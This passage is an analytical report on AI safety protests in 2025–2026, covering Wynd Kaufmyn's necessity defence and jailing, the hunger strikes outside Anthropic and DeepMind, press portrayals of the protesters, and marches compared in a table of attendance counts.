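The criminal case moved slowly. Prosecutors had charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and related offences over the demonstrations at OpenAI. A hearing on 21 November 2025 ended with a new trial date of 5 December (Levy, 2025, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*). The court then moved the trial to 29 January. When a trial opened later in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant.

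She did not deny blocking the door. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. California's standard jury instruction on this defence, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things, each of them as more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
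2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A defendant who fails on one element loses the defence, and a judge who finds too little evidence for any one element can keep the defence from the jury.

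Three of the six posed little difficulty for Kaufmyn. Nobody could accuse her of helping to create advanced AI. She plainly believed what she said, since she was ready to go to jail for it. A padlocked door is also a small danger compared with human extinction, although the District Attorney accused the protesters of endangering public safety, and PauseAI US has objected that such blockades obstruct people trying to get out.

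The emergency was much harder to prove. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Reichstadter claimed a right to take nonviolent action against "an imminent threat to our lives". The necessity defense fits best where harm is about to happen, as when someone breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard. In February 2025 no one could say which AI system would cause a catastrophe, or when. The activists' best reply is that a superintelligence might leave no time to react, so the last chance to prevent the harm could come years before it happens. That argument is coherent, but to accept it a court would have to treat a forecast on which experts disagree as an emergency.

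The activists argued in effect that they had no legal alternative because lawful means were not working. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable and spoke in Kaufmyn's support, compared the companies to someone holding a gun to everyone's head while the public is told to lie down and take it. But courts usually ask whether lawful means were available, not whether they had already worked. At the time, PauseAI was lobbying and marching within the law, and the police had offered to let Kaufmyn protest on the pavement.

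Protesters who plead necessity also often fail because their act could not have prevented the harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered activists who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona to oppose American involvement in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, where people break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. The court reasoned that such an act is unlikely to stop the harm on its own and that protesters can always lobby instead. The ruling does not bind California's courts on California law, but its reasoning applies closely to putting a chain on one entrance on a Saturday. Reichstadter himself said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", but attention can change policy only through other people's decisions.

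A California precedent is a further obstacle to the necessity defence. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeals court denied it to anti-abortion protesters who had trespassed at a clinic, because the abortions they wanted to prevent were legal. The same reasoning could apply to Stop AI, since OpenAI's research was also legal. Stop AI could reply that abortion was then a constitutional right and that training a superintelligence is not.

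Kaufmyn's strongest witness addressed the remaining element, the fifth, which was reasonableness. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified for the defence that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to give rigorous guarantees of safety. His evidence could show that a reasonable person may fear AI, but the instruction requires that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. A juror could accept everything Russell said about the danger and still doubt that the blockade met this test.

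It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert formally put the defence to the jury. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn had predicted a trial of about ten days if he allowed it and a shorter one if he didn't. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* says that the jury rejected her necessity argument, and the Israeli outlet ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) says that jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. These reports and Russell's appearance suggest that the jury at least heard the argument. But neither outlet reports a ruling, and a judge can admit testimony about a danger without telling jurors that it could excuse the offence.

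### Conviction and jail

In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four misdemeanour counts:

- interfering with a business (section 602.1(a) of the California Penal Code)
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse at a riot (section 409)

The last count sounds worse than what happened, because section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave. The first count, business interference, may have been dismissed. Mishaan said that Begert dismissed it "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, but news reports in August still listed it among her convictions.

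District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called the verdict a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety. Kaufmyn said it made her disappointed in humans. Both may have read too much into it. Jurors don't give reasons, and these jurors could have shared Kaufmyn's view of AI and still convicted her if they thought she could have moved to the pavement.

Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed she would get about 30 days. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order, but there are no reports that she announced an appeal against the conviction.

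Kaufmyn, by then 69, entered San Francisco County Jail on 14 August and expected to serve seven days, since each day counted as two. While in jail she gave a telephone interview, broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. She spoke of AI systems taking control and perhaps killing everyone, and also of surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza. News outlets described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been jailed earlier, but he was awaiting trial rather than serving a sentence. Police arrested him outside OpenAI in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to keep away, and KQED found that the jail was holding him without bond.

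Kaufmyn's two co-defendants had not faced a jury when the court sentenced her. Evangelista had issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest after he failed to appear in November. Reichstadter was free again by the time her trial opened, but the outcome of his charges is unclear.

The trial attracted some media attention, but only late. About 20 supporters came to the press conference on its opening day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, as the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday. Foreign and national media took an interest once she was going to jail, roughly as one would expect from Sharp's tactic of seeking imprisonment.

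By then, Kaufmyn said, Stop AI had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the whole board of supervisors, San Francisco's legislature, starting with its president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once come to her divorce party. She knew him from his time on City College's board.

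## The hunger strikes of 2025 and how the press portrays the protesters

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside a different company while awaiting trial over the blockades of OpenAI. He last ate on the evening of 31 August 2025, then lived on water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Two men in London followed his example outside Google DeepMind. Neither company responded, according to Morgan.

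### September 2025

On Monday 1 September Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, for a meeting about the dangers of AI, and he later said he would fast until Amodei agreed to one (The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025)). Reichstadter, who was 45, had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

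His public statement followed two days later and also appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for years, as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*. In it he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions", repair the harm they had done and do everything they could to end the race. He gave the Standard three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

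Around 5 September, Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's building near King's Cross. His statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, borrows much of Reichstadter's language but ends with a narrower request. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same, whereas Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

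Dazed reported that Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined the hunger strike on Trazzi's third day. He joked that London was quicker to reach than San Francisco. In his statement, Sheremet wrote that the companies were racing to build uncontrollable systems able to do anything humans can, and he pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

After about a week, Trazzi announced on Thursday 11 September that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Two days later Sheremet, who was about a week into his own fast, talked with Reichstadter by video call with a reporter present. Reichstadter advised the younger man on what to take, then told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Sheremet planned to continue,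 and had spoken of fasting for one to three weeks in all.

Reichstadter stopped at the end of the month without meeting Amodei. In his closing message, he blamed "corrupt and inept governments" for protecting the companies. Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, claims that the London protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". That may well be true, but the support did not lead DeepMind to comment publicly.

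### How a hunger strike is meant to work

A hunger strike is partly a way to show sincerity. Anyone can sign a letter or hold a banner for an afternoon, but few people would go a month without food for a belief they only pretended to hold. The strike doesn't show that the belief is true, though, which is a serious limitation for this cause because people who doubt that AI will kill everyone usually think the activists are mistaken, not lying.

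A fast also puts moral pressure on a named person, because the striker suffers in public and says how that person could end the suffering. This works only if the person can grant the demand and people whose opinion he values will blame him for refusing. Prisoners are well placed to exert this pressure because the state is responsible for their health and has to give way, feed them by force or let them die in its custody. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter. He was free to go home and eat, and the company could expect the fast to end eventually if it said nothing.

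A company can wait out a hunger striker who isn't willing to die. Even if he is willing, the company may refuse his demand, because halting frontier development would mean giving up much of its business. The movement would then lose one of its most committed members. Trazzi took the safer course when he listened to his doctors.

The appeal was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*. One commenter argued that coercing Anthropic was out of the question and that wide publicity was unlikely because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public concern. The commenter therefore expected the strike only to harm Reichstadter and anyone who copied him, and reported the post to the moderators. Another member replied that effective altruists dismiss hunger strikes too quickly. This member had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was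 about 90 per cent confident that they work, but was very unsure whether the same is true of hunger strikes.

The worry that others would imitate the strikers proved correct. Trazzi fasted in support of Reichstadter, Sheremet joined Trazzi, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told the Standard that she might begin a fast of her own. The strikers saw this as success, since a dozen people fasting are harder to ignore than one. But each new recruit also runs a medical risk, and will have achieved very little by it if the company ignores the larger group too.

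Some LessWrong readers were puzzled that Reichstadter targeted Anthropic, because it has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. One reader defended the choice, writing that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a man starving at their door would start arguments inside the company, especially if security guards threw him out. The reader added that Amodei had warned about AI so often that he would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker. Both points are strongest if the company reacts, but Anthropic neither removed Reichstadter nor met with him.

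Reichstadter took his model of protest from the American civil rights movement. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama. By his account, 5,000 schoolchildren were arrested, the public changed its mind, and the Civil Rights Act followed directly. He did not mention that police used dogs and fire hoses on marchers in front of cameras. Those pictures did much to change public opinion, and his hunger strike on a quiet pavement in San Francisco produced none like them.

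Trazzi's demand was better suited to a hunger strike. A company that promises to stop if everyone else stops has to change almost nothing while its rivals carry on, so a refusal is hard to defend. The promise would not slow AI development by itself for the same reason, but it would give campaigners a commitment from one chief executive that they could put to the others. Within months they had something resembling that commitment.

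### Hassabis's answer at Davos

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Robert Wright's account of the exchange from his newsletter. In Wright's paraphrase, Chang asked Hassabis to imagine that every other big AI company in the world was willing to "pause" the development of bigger models. The pause would, in her words, be "to give regulation time to catch up" and "to give society time to adjust to some of these changes". She then asked, "Would you advocate for that?"

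"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said he was already on record about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed that developers "would maybe collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as AGI came close.

Trazzi had asked Hassabis for a promise on DeepMind's behalf, but Hassabis gave a hedged personal opinion about a hypothetical case. He did not say that DeepMind would stop, or how he would verify that the others had. He did accept that a collective pause could be worth advocating. DeepMind had ignored two hunger strikers in September, so it was unlikely to have volunteered that view.

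The hunger strike probably had little to do with it. Chang's question could have come from Trazzi's protest, but it could just as easily have come from the 2023 open letter or the October 2025 superintelligence statement, and Hassabis presented his view as an old one. Trazzi had also claimed success before the interview, when he released a 22-minute documentary about the strike on 8 January. He pointed to coverage in the Verge, the Telegraph and Sky News and to the sympathy of DeepMind staff.

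Trazzi later led marches under the name Stop the AI Race, whose website cites the "I think so" answer and asks the head of every major laboratory for a conditional commitment, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026).

### Another fast at Anthropic

Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company went public. His main demand was that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his other demands included an end to all AI training and the use of at least 80 per cent of the company's cash and revenue to lobby for a treaty.

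Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). He also wanted Anthropic to warn its users directly about its product. A warning would be an easy way for the company to end the strike, as a meeting would have been in Reichstadter's case, but it would not affect the training runs. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was on his tenth day without food on 2 December.

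Callender was open about counting on press coverage to win. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days." A striker whom the company can ignore depends on reporters to tell people that he is there and explain what he wants.

### How reporters described the strikers

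No one appears to have published a content analysis of press coverage of AI safety protesters, in which researchers classify a large sample of articles by fixed rules. Comparing individual articles can show the range of portrayals, but not how common each one is.

The press let the hunger strikers of 2025 speak for themselves. Business Insider printed Trazzi's first-person account, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), and introduced him as a former AI safety researcher. The Standard quoted four protesters but no outside expert and nobody from Anthropic, and it summarised the company's emphasis on safety research in one sentence. Its readers got expert opinion mostly from the protesters, who cited Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement that Amodei had signed. This favours the activists because nobody in the article disputes their reading of the science,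 but sceptical readers have only the activists' word for that reading.

Reporters were less careful with the demands. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise a halt if all its main rivals halted too. The summary above his own essay in Business Insider says he was urging Hassabis to halt new model releases. The site's news report, *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), says both men demanded that AI companies halt AI development. The Standard reported Trazzi's condition correctly but also attributed it to Reichstadter, who had set no such condition.

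When the press leaves out a striker's condition for eating again, a request that asks very little of a company can look like a request to shut down. The omission also changes what counts as failure. In March 2026 Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* looked back on "a daring hunger strike" that had failed to pause the development of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Nearly every protest fails by that standard. Reichstadter had invited the judgement by demanding that Anthropic stop, but his condition for eating again was only a meeting.

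Journalists described Reichstadter in different ways. An article excerpted in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* described him hunched on a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker had given him. Morgan found him "almost frail". *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) introduced him to Epoch Times readers as a former jewellery business owner who had put a 20-year career on hold. Wilkins, in *Defiance AI-o*, described him as an activist speaking out during a "grueling" fast. These portraits are sympathetic, but they focus mostly on his endurance, and details such as his career and his walker don't help readers judge whether superintelligence is dangerous.

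Other outlets treated the fasts as a curiosity. TechSpot labelled midian182's 2025 story, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, "WTF?!", though the story also quoted Reichstadter's statement. Gizmodo's Davis wrote of "someone going by the name Elliot Callender", as if the name might be false. Tom's Hardware called him "a fellow" who seemed "gung-ho", and its headline said that he "threatens" to go on for more than 40 days. Yet the same article was more informative about the dispute than most of the kinder profiles. It explained recursive self-improvement and gave its defenders' main argument, that if one laboratory or country stops, another will carry on. It also reported Callender's answer, a treaty, and the difficulty of checking what happens inside a data centre.

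Sympathetic writers could also replace the protesters' reasons with their own. In its March article, Futurism suggested that whether Claude would turn on humanity "may be beside the point", because the US military was already using it to pick targets. Many readers will find that more urgent than extinction, but addressing it would require limits on how armies use AI, which an army could accept while companies kept building more capable systems.

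### Kaufmyn's jailing

When Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for her part in the blockade of OpenAI, reporters had more people to quote than they had during the hunger strikes. They could quote the prosecutor, who called the verdict a warning to others, a defence lawyer, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science who had testified at her trial about the danger. Russell's testimony supported Kaufmyn's fear, whereas the hunger strikers had to cite famous names themselves to support theirs.

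Headlines portrayed her as a person of conscience, or at least a local character. IBTimes UK led with "Regain Your Humanity". The Israeli outlet ynet called her the first in the world. Gazetteer SF, which had covered the case before larger outlets noticed it, mentioned her hope of reconnecting with Rafael Mandelman, a local politician she knew. Democracy Now! broadcast her explanation by telephone from jail. The District Attorney, however, presented her as a danger to the public. A 69-year-old retired teacher is hard to portray that way, and the coverage might have been harsher if one of the younger founders had been convicted instead.

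Even a sympathetic report of a trial tends to say little about what the protesters demand, because the court had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law, not whether to ban superintelligence. Readers learned that she had chained a door because she feared AI, but they could easily have missed that Stop AI wants a permanent ban and PauseAI wants a treaty. That difference became important to both groups that spring.

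### After the attack on Altman's home

After the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house in April 2026, press coverage turned to the activists' own conduct. In Fortune, Sharon Goldman explained who PauseAI and Stop AI were and interviewed Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI. The article portrayed both women as responsible organisers, but they had to spend much of the interview explaining that they were not dangerous. Reporters had good reason to ask, because the suspect had posted in both groups' online forums.

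Not everyone in the movement came under suspicion. In May, Reichstadter climbed a 168-foot bridge arch in Washington and stayed there for five nights to protest against the war on Iran and against AI. Democracy Now!'s *Meet the Ex-Marine Who Scaled D.C. Bridge to Protest Iran War* presented him as a conscientious objector who had left the Marines in 2003 after refusing to go to Iraq, and let him explain his belief in nonviolence. The Epoch Times had described him as a jeweller. Both descriptions may be accurate, and each suits the outlet that chose it.

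In July the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, called the people on one of Trazzi's marches "AI-hating protestors" and repeated a report that he had led them in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. But it also printed the group's single demand in full, including the condition that every other major laboratory do the same. Futurism's friendlier article in March was less exact about the demand. Because the group's case depends on that condition, the Financial Express's coverage may have served it better.

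Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of AI doom, argues that the rhetoric of doom radicalises people, which is a more serious charge than eccentricity. If you believe a company is about to kill your children, almost anything you do to stop it can look like self-defence. Some activists do talk this way. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), a blog post, quotes a newspaper feature in which Reichstadter says of AI executives that "they're trying to kill you and your family". This accuses the executives of intending murder, not just of recklessness. Stop AI's own adviser, Remmelt Ellen, had voiced a worry similar to Weiss-Blatt's after Sam Kirchner's disappearance.

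Elmore said in her defence that the suspect had used a server separate from her organisation's channels. That addresses who belongs to PauseAI US, but not Weiss-Blatt's charge, which is about the effect of a message on people the organisation never meets and so can't vet.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, has written about violent hostility to technology among anarchists and eco-extremists. That hostility is much older than the campaign against superintelligence, so an attack on a technology executive may have nothing to do with fears of AI doom. In this case, however, the suspect had sought out the two groups that campaign on AI, so the rhetoric about doom can't be ruled out as an influence.

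If alarming words reliably made people violent, it would also be hard to explain why so few have become violent. Tens of thousands have signed statements about extinction, and the heads of the companies have issued such warnings themselves. Writing for Mission Local in December 2026, Pho was struck by how reluctant most AI safety advocates are to take drastic measures, given how urgent they say the danger is. This doesn't rule out a weaker version of Weiss-Blatt's claim, that such words leave almost everyone peaceful but push a very few who are already unstable or angry into violence. Activists who believe the danger is real can't avoid that risk by keeping quiet, but they can describe the danger without saying that anyone is trying to kill your family.

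## Marches and walkouts, 2023 to 2026

Few opponents of frontier AI have fasted or gone to jail, but many more have marched. A march takes each person only an afternoon, but it needs a crowd to have much effect, and PauseAI rarely drew one in its first two years. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only Joseph Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) celebrated an international day of PauseAI protests on 21 October that year but didn't say how many people took part. It also advertised a protest at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November. By Miller's account, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people before about the spring of 2025.

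The crowds grew in 2026. On 28 February, PauseAI UK and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They wanted the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as the first step towards binding international regulation. The main partner was Pull the Plug, a group Harry Atkinson had founded a few months earlier to oppose harms AI is already causing. Activists worried about extinction have often been at odds with those fighting present harms, so Miller considered the joint march itself a success. He thought PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug each brought about half the crowd.

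Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a speaker who listed safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity as separate concerns and said that everyone had "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Afterwards the marchers split into small groups to discuss their fears, and the organisers welcomed disagreement.

PauseAI estimated the crowd at more than 300. Pull the Plug estimated 500, according to Miller. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled marching with "thousands of other people", which is hard to believe because both organisers' estimates were in the hundreds.

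### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, founded Stop the AI Race and led its first march through San Francisco on 21 March 2026. By his count, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. Their one demand was that the head of every major AI laboratory promise to pause if the others do. Trazzi had sought the same promise in his hunger strike, but not from every laboratory.

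A narrow demand can attract people whom a broader protest would put off. Robin Sloan, a writer who has worked with language models for ten years, joined the group's second march on 11 July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD", but he came because the protesters had an objective that companies could conceivably meet. He also quotes a recent post in which the Anthropic Institute says it expects that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. That is close to what the marchers wanted, but the necessary verification systems do not yet exist.

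The July march went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A photograph by Hunter (2026) in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* shows the crowd crossing the Fourth Street bridge behind a large "Stop the AI Race" banner. Police closed streets for the marchers and made no arrests, according to *San Francisco*, a report on the left-wing German site rf-news. The report lists six groups in the coalition behind the march, including PauseAI, Stop AI, and a consumer campaign called QuitGPT.

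Marchers in a coalition that size had other complaints besides the single demand. Some placards read "Stop slop", and Financial Express found marchers worried about rising rents, job cuts and environmental damage. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, describes a mix of university students, AI professionals and longtime residents. One student, Aleesa Carbo, was on a research fellowship whose graduates often go to work at companies such as Anthropic. She doubted that demonstrations would be enough on their own, but thought they might prompt people to contact their elected representatives.

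The march was meant to reach people like Carbo. Walking from one office to the next lets the protesters put their case to the people who would have to carry out a pause. But the marches in March and July were both on Saturdays, when most employees were presumably at home.

The group held a march on a working day, Thursday 17 September. It went from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose office was next to Dreamforce, a technology conference with about 43,000 visitors and speakers including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that the protesters urged employees of both companies to leave their jobs. The march ended at City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. The day before, the organiser Max Blair had told KTVU that the cause needed "a groundswell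 of public support" (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). Africanews reported only "dozens" of marchers. Marching on a Thursday may have greatly reduced turnout, because most people who are free on a Saturday have work or classes that day.

The campaign's demands also widened during the year. By July Trazzi's group wanted an international agreement that would include China, leave existing AI systems in use and stop companies from training more capable ones. On 14 November it asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following Thursday, for a treaty banning superintelligence. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who marched that day, told the news agency AFP that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would do so if only the United States slowed down.

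About 150 people marched in San Francisco, according to an AFP report published by TVN, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Stop the AI Race had called rallies in about 20 cities that day, including Montreal and Berlin. The head of the French PauseAI group counted about a hundred people in Paris. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, joined the rally in Washington. Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, admitted that the movement might sound like a whisper so far, but she thought that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise.

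### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and push Congress to regulate the technology, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable organised a walkout in about 50 American cities and college campuses on Tuesday 20 October.

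The protesters' shared slogan was a "freeze" on AI development. According to Boston 25 News (2026), the organiser David Green said development should stop until stronger safety measures and public oversight are in place. He and his colleagues cited jobs, privacy and safety. Students walked out of classes at Northeastern University, and demonstrators gathered at the Massachusetts State House, where the president of the state teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens". Outside OpenAI in San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

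These demands share a slogan, but no single policy would satisfy them all. A school board could take screens out of classrooms without affecting any company's research, and a halt to training larger models would still leave existing data centres using water. This breadth helps Irreplaceable, because many people who would never march about superintelligence will turn out over their job or their town's water supply. It also gives the campaign links to unions, which already have members, staff and meeting halls, whereas Trazzi has to recruit marchers a few at a time.

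The advantage did not show in San Francisco, where KQED counted about two dozen protesters, far fewer than Stop the AI Race had brought out there in July. The city may be a poor test of a national coalition, and a Tuesday walkout is harder for people to join than a Saturday march. The two campaigns also overlap more than one would expect from their slogans, since Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally.

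The known participants differ. Stop the AI Race draws AI researchers, software engineers and readers of books about extinction, along with local people who worry about rents and layoffs. Irreplaceable draws students, teachers and people who already campaign on other causes. Nobody appears to have surveyed either crowd, so this comparison relies on the people reporters happened to quote and the signs they photographed.

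Nobody has published a national total for the walkout either. If each of the 50 places had drawn as many people as San Francisco, about two dozen, roughly 1,200 would have taken part, well above the organisers' counts for London in February. That would show wide reach, but a company can easily overlook two dozen people outside its office.

### The Anthropic listing and the march on Downing Street

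On Thursday 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters went to its headquarters in San Francisco and to the Nasdaq exchange in New York. The San Francisco protesters had a single demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement. Their speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes Coxon as saying that it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invest in the company.

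This protest was held at the company's entrance on a working day, so it had a better chance of reaching employees than a weekend march. David Krueger of Evitable still doubted that it would influence many of them, and said some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance and police arrested about four people.

The New York protesters had broader concerns. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, which relays a Guardian report, describes flags against "tech oligarchs", immigration enforcement and war. Participants also objected to surveillance cameras and environmental harm. They asked for something closer to Irreplaceable's freeze, while West Coast protesters targeting the same company that day asked for a specific limit on AI research.

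Two days later PauseAI UK held its own march in London, from the BBC to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) describes placards that read "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat". Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes marchers aged 24, 33 and 60, all of whom spoke of extinction. The 33-year-old, who gave his name as Chris, knew his fear sounded "incredibly science fiction". He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and treated cyber security as a separate problem. Another marcher, Tim, compared a ban on superintelligence with the worldwide ban on ozone-damaging chemicals.

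Both outlets reported "hundreds" of marchers. The only specific count, about 1,000, came from a correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, who said most of them were young. The Russian site Podmoskovye Segodnya published his account.

The groups that had marched together in February called separate marches that autumn. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to the BBC on Saturday 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march had set off from there. It offered blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student marchers, and covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres but not extinction.

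### The counts side by side

| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Attendance, by who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft's lobbying office | PauseAI | Pause | No figure |
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | Pause | Miller: 2 |
| 21 October 2023 | Several countries | PauseAI | Pause | No figure |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | Pause | No figure |
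| 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | Keep promises on safety testing | No figure; PauseAI called it its biggest so far |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads publicly back a pause | PauseAI: more than 300. Pull the Plug: 500. A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK: "thousands" |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | Trazzi: nearly 200 |
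| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | Conditional pause | Hindustan Times, citing the Chronicle: over 200. Sloan: "low hundreds". rf-news: about 350. Financial Express: about 400 |
| 15 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | Government halts the next generation of AI | No figure |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause and treaty | Africanews: "dozens" |
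| 20 October 2026 | Some 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze | KQED, San Francisco only: about two dozen |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, with rallies called in some 20 cities | Stop the AI Race | US–China treaty banning superintelligence | AFP, San Francisco: about 150. Organiser, Paris: about 100 |
| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco, Anthropic | Ban RSI and others | Ban on recursive self-improvement | IBTimes UK: more than 100. The Guardian: about three dozen by 11:00 |
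| 19 November 2026 | New York, Nasdaq | Several causes | Freeze and stricter regulation | The Guardian: about 30 |
| 21 November 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | Pause and regulation | A News: "hundreds". TASS: about 1,000 |

Differences in when and how people counted can explain several of the disagreements. The Guardian counted the crowd outside Anthropic at 11:00, and more people may have come later, so both figures for that protest could be right. Miller's figures are for the largest number present at any one moment, which leaves out people who had already gone home. The February march was the first PauseAI protest where he could never see everyone at once, and he calls his estimate of 300 highly uncertain.

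News reports are not always independent of the organisers. In November, A News and Yeni Şafak both described the February march in almost the same sentence as PauseAI's press release, including the figure of "more than 300 people". Readers could mistake these for three separate counts. The TASS figure is independent of PauseAI, but TASS is a state agency and may have its own reasons for making a protest at a British prime minister's door look large.

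### Does attendance double every seven months?

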